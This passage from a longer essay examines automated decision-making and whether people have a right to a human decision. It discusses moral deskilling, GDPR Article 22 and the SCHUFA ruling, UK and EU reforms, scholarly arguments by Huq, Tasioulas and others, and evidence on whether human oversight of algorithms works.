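One argument for leaving moral decisions to people applies even if machines make them well and the public approves. Moral judgement is partly a skill, which people develop through practice. If they hand over their moral decisions, they will get worse at making them and eventually be unable to tell whether the machines are deciding well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor discussed this danger in 2015 as "moral deskilling".

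The management scholars Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum make a related argument in MIT Sloan Management Review. They write that judgement relies on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning. As people replace judgement with calculation, they may come to think of what is right as merely the calculation's correct output. On this view, a manager who always follows a program's hiring scores could lose both the habit of asking whether the scores are fair and the ability to answer.

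The evidence that using AI erodes skill comes mostly from skills other than moral judgement. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which office workers who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. People may sensibly put less effort into tasks that a machine does well, so this doesn't show that they lost skill. A 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres comes closer to measuring lost skill. Before the centres introduced an AI aid, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations done without the aid. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

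Doctors could detect this decline by counting adenomas, but there is no comparable measure of moral skill, and people who had lost some of it might be the last to notice. The argument is therefore hard to test, and a lack of direct evidence is not very reassuring.

Calculators have made most people worse at long division, and few regret it. Erler and Müller (2025) observe in *AI as IA* that a calculator relieves us of mathematical reasoning without making us better at it, and some people might be content with moral advisers of the same kind. Anyone can check a calculator with another calculator, but two moral advisers may disagree, and someone then has to judge between them.

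Erler and Müller also describe proposals for advisers that would support judgement instead of replacing it. One would work from the user's own stated values and warn her when she was tired or biased. Another would ask questions, as Socrates did, to make her think harder. It might ask the man what his sister would say if she learned later that he had known, and that could well improve his judgement. But people who want an answer may prefer a chatbot that gives them one, and companies have an incentive to supply it.

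Practice does not guarantee skill either. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study decided cases regularly, but most of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Prediction is only part of moral judgement, but the same is probably true of the other parts. People learn from practice when they find out about their mistakes, and officials rarely hear what became of the people they judged.

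Applying the argument to decisions about other people also raises a question of fairness. A defendant whom a program would have released could reasonably object to being jailed so that judges can stay in practice. The argument therefore seems strongest for choices about one's own life and for decisions that officials make at least as well as the machine.

It also applies to the people who review machines. If programs settle the easy cases and pass on the hard ones, reviewers will face the hardest decisions without having learned on simpler ones. An agency could have its officials decide a random sample of ordinary cases before they see the program's answer. They would stay in practice, and the agency would learn how often they and the program disagree. It could then check who was right about the facts, and require officials to give their reasons when the disagreement was about what a claimant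 deserved. Giving reasons would also help them practise the skill.

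## A general right to a human decision

The laws on medical cover and dismissal each require a human to make certain decisions, but only in one field. Since 1978 some legislators have tried to write one rule for all fields. With a general right to a human decision, they would not have to anticipate every new use of automation, but the same wording would have to suit a loan refusal, a benefits claim and a prison sentence.

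### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

In January 1978, after an outcry over a plan to link the government's files on citizens, France passed a law on data processing and civil liberties. The law barred courts from relying even partly on an automated profile in decisions about someone's conduct. It also barred administrative and private decisions based solely on such a profile, so a benefits office could use a personality profile only alongside other evidence.

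Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them on matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that a human decision-maker might attach too much importance to a computer's apparently objective answer, but Article 15 did not cover that risk because it applied only when no person took part in the decision.

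The article had little effect. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), mentions a single German case that touched on it, in which the court held that the article did not cover credit scoring.

### Article 22 clause by clause

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. It binds companies and most public bodies directly, and regulators can impose large fines. Article 22 contains the current version of the right.

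Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and a program refuses her. Article 22 begins by giving her a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Nobody considered her application, so the decision was solely automated. Unlike the loss of a state benefit, the refusal doesn't change her legal rights, but the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a similarly significant effect. According to official guidance that Huq cites, most targeted advertising has no such effect, though an intrusive advert that exploits someone's known vulnerabilities might.

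The article's second paragraph makes three exceptions. The lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. A lender with 50,000 applications a day might argue that it could not offer online loans otherwise.

Under the third paragraph, a lender that relies on the contract or on her consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Under the last paragraph, the lender may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as her health or ethnic origin, unless she explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

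The exceptions make the right much weaker than its name suggests. When the contract exception applies, the program can decide the woman's application, and she can have a person review it only after the program has refused her.

The scope of Article 22 also depends on the word "solely". Under official guidance, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, but the GDPR does not specify how thorough the review must be. Clyde (2021) objected in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies could avoid Article 22 just by setting up review departments. The Amsterdam court's judgment against Uber has since made that riskier.

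### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because only the lender would have owed her an explanation, and the lender, unlike SCHUFA, did not know how the score worked.

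The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. This settled an old dispute about whether the article merely lets people object to automated decisions.

It did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always leads to refusal. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. This suggests heavy reliance but does not prove it, because staff who studied each file independently might also refuse 98 if the score is accurate. An auditor could learn more by giving staff the same files with different scores and counting how many decisions change.

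The reasoning could apply to many of the scores that officials and managers use. If caseworkers nearly always follow a fraud score, the program that produces it may be making the decision, even though a caseworker signs the letter.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) had argued that people need a good explanation even to judge whether a decision is worth contesting.

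### Reforms in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been free to automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

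The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and makes the extent of profiling relevant to that test. This is better than using the word "solely" without a definition. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a government that wanted to automate its own services could weaken the protection without a new Act.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The lender in the example would no longer face the objection that its staff could read applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

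The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the states had agreed a negotiating position on the whole package. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 remains in force until a new law passes.

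### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

*The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that people use the phrase for three different rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out beforehand and have a person decide, and to exclude machines altogether from a class of decisions. According to the paper, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of the right, though not all the same one. British law now mainly provides the right to contest. In 2022 the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed an opt-out "where appropriate". The French rule for courts excludes machines.

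Suppose a city decides who qualifies for emergency housing, and a program can make each decision in a day while an official takes three months. If applicants can contest the program's decision, most of them get housing quickly and only those it refuses have to wait for an official. If they can opt out, each must choose before knowing what the program would decide, and someone sleeping in her car would find it hard to choose a three-month wait. If the city bars automated decisions, everybody waits three months, including those who would have preferred the program.

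*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed method for assessing AI projects, favours an opt-out for people who feel that dealing with a machine threatens their dignity. An opt-out is reasonable for someone who wants to describe a bereavement to a person rather than a chatbot. It would not work for donor livers, because a patient who opted out of the Transplant Benefit Score would still compete for the same livers as patients who had not, and somebody would have to rank her against them.

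A right to contest a decision also doesn't specify whether a person or a program hears the challenge. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which examined submissions about AI policy, notes that the reviewer of a human decision has always been human, but that a second program could review the first one's decision. One submission claimed an innate right to a final decision by a person. Two academics argued that people should be able to demand human review whenever AI has assisted a decision, even if a person made it.

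All three rights depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's, and the conference paper warns that hybrid decisions will make this harder. For instance, a program might rank 500 job applicants and a manager might choose whom to hire after reading only the top 20 applications, so that no person considers the other 480. Clyde describes a similar arrangement in social media, where human moderators judge only the posts that a program has flagged but not removed.

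Huq argues that no decision is purely a machine's, since people choose the machine's design and training data. If any human contribution were enough, every decision would satisfy the right. He concludes that the right must be about timing, and requires a person to consider the case after the machine has classified the individual. This reading helps with the 480 applicants, whose rejections nobody has considered since the program ranked them. It helps less when a program drafts an opinion and a judge edits it, because she considers the case afterwards but may never form her own view.

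### Huq's four justifications

Huq asks whether anything justifies a general right to a human decision. He considers only decisions by which governments give individuals benefits or coerce them, and only tasks with many cases and enough past data for useful predictions. These include welfare claims, bail, and the predictive part of sentencing.

Huq argues that accuracy does not justify a general right to a human decision, because machine learning generally makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He adds that courts promise only a procedure with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision, which is why the standard of proof in criminal trials is less than certainty. Preferring human decisions can lead to worse results even when nobody is judging a person. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a very effective program for finding defective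 water pipes. When people made the choices instead, they found far fewer.

The next justification is that the person affected may want to take part in the decision, whether or not this changes the result. Huq doubts that a human official offers this person much. A defendant without legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm, and a claimant may feel humiliated when a powerful stranger examines her failings, and might find a machine easier to deal with. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that people always feel more respected by people, but it does not address Susienka's argument that someone should take responsibility for what happens to a defendant. A defendant could be owed that even if he would feel more comfortable dealing with a machine.

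The person affected may also have information that the machine lacks. Catherine Taylor lost a job opportunity because of the faulty background check, and another faulty check led to a refusal of housing assistance until an official investigated. Huq agrees that she deserved better, but argues that a right to human review could cause more mistakes than it corrects. Reviewers will sometimes believe people who are wrong or lying, and the people who appeal may be those with money and education rather than those with the best cases.

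Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of those 100 claimants appeal, and 45 win. Another 300 appeal from among the 900 whom the program rightly refused, and 60 of them win. The appeals raise the number of mistakes from 100 to 115, made up of 55 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful payments.

Huq is right that review has made matters worse if a wrongful payment counts the same as a wrongful refusal. But if a wrongful refusal leaves a family without rent and is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, review reduces the total harm from 400 to 280. Review is worthwhile here whenever a wrongful refusal is more than a third worse than a wrongful payment. Huq rightly insists that wrongful payments also do harm, and in a bail case the equivalent mistake may lead to a violent crime. Deciding whether review is worthwhile therefore still requires a moral judgement about how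 bad each kind of mistake is, which error rates cannot provide.

Huq also cites evidence, including studies of probation officers, that people who override formulas usually make predictions worse. His other example is less convincing. Differences between judges' sentences grew sharply after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Greater variation may well be unfair, but it does not prove that the sentences were worse on average, since the guidelines could have been too harsh.

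A third kind of justification is about how the state behaves, since it might owe people reasons for its decisions or treatment as individuals. Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a program's designers have reasons for building it as they do. Those reasons may be good, but they explain why the program uses a certain factor and don't show whether its record of a particular claimant is correct.

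Huq discusses individual treatment using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but she would believe this even if it were red, whereas someone looking at the screen would see the difference. Similarly, a statistic about people like the defendant would be the same if he were innocent. Huq accepts that this matters when the state blames someone for a past act, but thinks it does not matter for predictions, which are the main official use of machine learning. The exception for blame may be larger than he suggests, because the Dutch authorities were supposedly only predicting which applications contained errors, but ended up labelling parents as fraudsters.

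Finally, human decisions might benefit society as a whole. They could slow the use of drones, guard against automation bias, limit the power of large organisations and allow the law to develop. Huq takes these concerns seriously, but thinks an individual right is a poor way to address them because it relies on scattered people choosing to use it. A legislature could instead order an audit or restrict the organisation directly.

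Huq concedes that machines are unsuitable for decisions with ethical components, now and for the foreseeable future. But he also counts bail as a suitable task, even though someone has to make the ethical decision of how much risk justifies jail. His position is consistent only if people choose that threshold beforehand and the machine then applies it. That arrangement is reasonable, but it doesn't account for defendants whose circumstances those people never considered.

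### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. The program should not use flawed training data, should meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, he prefers to enforce this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits.

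Huq's example is MiDAS, the system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it identified 40,195 claims as fraudulent without human involvement, and about 85% of these findings, some 34,000, were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% of their findings of fraud were false. Huq concludes that neither process was good enough. The two figures may cover different kinds of claim, but they hardly support his view that adding people tends to increase mistakes, and even poor reviewers may help when a program is this inaccurate.

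Huq's remedy would have been better than 34,000 separate appeals, because an auditor who checked a few hundred findings would have had reason to switch the system off. Robodebt also supports him, since the scheme continued while claimants won appeal after appeal. But the Federal Court ruled that averaging was unlawful in a case brought by a single claimant, so individual challenges can expose a fault that an agency would prefer its auditors not to find.

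A claimant may also need help before an audit is complete. If a false record stops her benefit tomorrow, it doesn't help her that the program is right about most people. Audits don't settle what equality requires either, because someone has to choose between conflicting standards of fairness before an auditor can apply one, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, develops Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He thinks people should have whichever decision is better, and that they may one day demand a right to a machine's. Some people wait years for an official's decision and then receive a perfunctory one. He also mentions eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. People who use it are more likely to return to the site than people who never have a dispute,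 though that may be partly because frequent customers have more disputes.

Coglianese's standard is attractive where people agree on what "better" means. For example, nearly everyone wants fewer false accusations of fraud. But people disagree about how much mercy or deterrence should count in criminal sentencing, so a right to the better decision would not settle which sentence is better. Coglianese allows an exception for fundamental value choices, but as the carbon price and the five-year window show, programs also contain many smaller value choices.

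### Tasioulas and Shany

The philosopher John Tasioulas objects to judging decisions only by their results. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he argues that debates about AI judges have focused on whether their decisions conform to the law and neglected how those decisions are made. He stresses three features of a good process. Explainability means that people can learn the reasons for a decision. Answerability means that somebody takes responsibility for it and can be called to account. Reciprocity means that the judge and the person judged relate to each other as fellow members of a community.

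Huq's comparison of error rates leaves this out. A program might give good explanations, and could even be more accurate than a person, without anyone being answerable for its decisions. But a public body could be answerable for them, as Australia's government eventually was for Robodebt, and reciprocity matters more in a criminal trial than in a dispute over a parking fine. Tasioulas himself does not conclude that AI should never replace a judge. His argument supports human judges in some courts, but it is a weak basis for a right to a human decision on every loan and benefit.

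The international lawyer Yuval Shany defends a broader right in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023). He argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a universal human right, which everyone would have regardless of status and which states would have to protect against companies as well as officials. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject certain solely automated decisions, and an African Union convention with a similar right came into force in June 2023. Shany also finds that lawmakers justify the right by appealing to dignity, participation, equality and protection from arbitrary power, which are familiar reasons for human rights.

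The number of laws is good evidence that states accept the idea, at least on paper, but weaker evidence that the idea is justified, because many countries model their data protection laws on Europe's. Shany also acknowledges that the laws differ over which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether they ban automated decisions or provide an opt-out or an appeal. A Council of Europe treaty, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This wording protects the chance to be heard more clearly than the right to have a human decide.

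A narrower right to a human judge would avoid some of these difficulties. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) bases such a right on the right to a fair trial. Courts already hold hearings, give reasons and allow appeals, so legislators could specify what the judge must do herself. They cannot easily do that for every organisation that uses a score.

### Whether human oversight works

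In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably notice errors or bias. The policies can also do harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame from the agency and the supplier to the official overseeing it.

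Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopts it. For example, an agency that promised to have caseworkers check fraud alerts would first have to test whether caseworkers can recognise false ones.

Later evidence mostly supports him. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Angelova and colleagues found a similar division among bail judges. A rule that requires human review everywhere will therefore help in some places and do harm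 in others. These experiments used tasks with known answers, so they cannot show whether people improve decisions about what someone deserves.

Clyde also argues that an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly would not have needed to automate them. This is a persuasive argument against reviewing every decision, but an agency can still review only refusals or appeals.

The legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He would stop protecting human decisions as such and instead foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the "loop" in which a program decides each case. For Robodebt, that could have meant consulting claimants and lawyers before the scheme began, hearing appeals afterwards, and giving an independent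 body the power to stop the whole scheme.

"On all counts" seems too harsh. Article 22 helped drivers in Amsterdam challenge Uber, and it gave people in Germany a claim against a company that had denied making any decision about them. In both cases, people gained a better chance of an explanation and a real review, which matters even if it does not improve accuracy. But Adams-Prassl is right that a person in the loop can do little about a badly chosen aim, so someone has to question the aim before the program starts.

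### A decision about a district

A load-shedding program might cut power to a line serving 3,000 homes based on the line's total demand and the district's average value of lost load. For a resident who relies on an electric heater or a breathing machine, the effect is at least as serious as being refused a loan.

She would still struggle to use Article 22. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and the program has none about her. The decision concerns a line, and she lives at the end of it. Huq calls Article 22 a "retail" right because it belongs to distinct individuals whom an algorithm has classified.

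If the utility instead used smart meters to disconnect 3,000 homes individually, choosing them by past consumption, the program would be processing personal data and making a decision about each household. Article 22 would probably apply, unless a law authorised the cuts. Residents would be just as cold in either case, but their protection would depend on the kind of switch the utility used.

Even if Article 22 did apply, none of the three forms of the right would help her much. By the time a reviewer heard her objection, the power would have been off for hours, and restoring it would mean cutting off another district. She cannot opt out because she shares the line with her neighbours. Excluding machines would rule out the relays that protect the whole grid. She could, however, object before the winter if the regulator published the order of disconnection, and a regulator with the power to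 change that order could move her district down the list.
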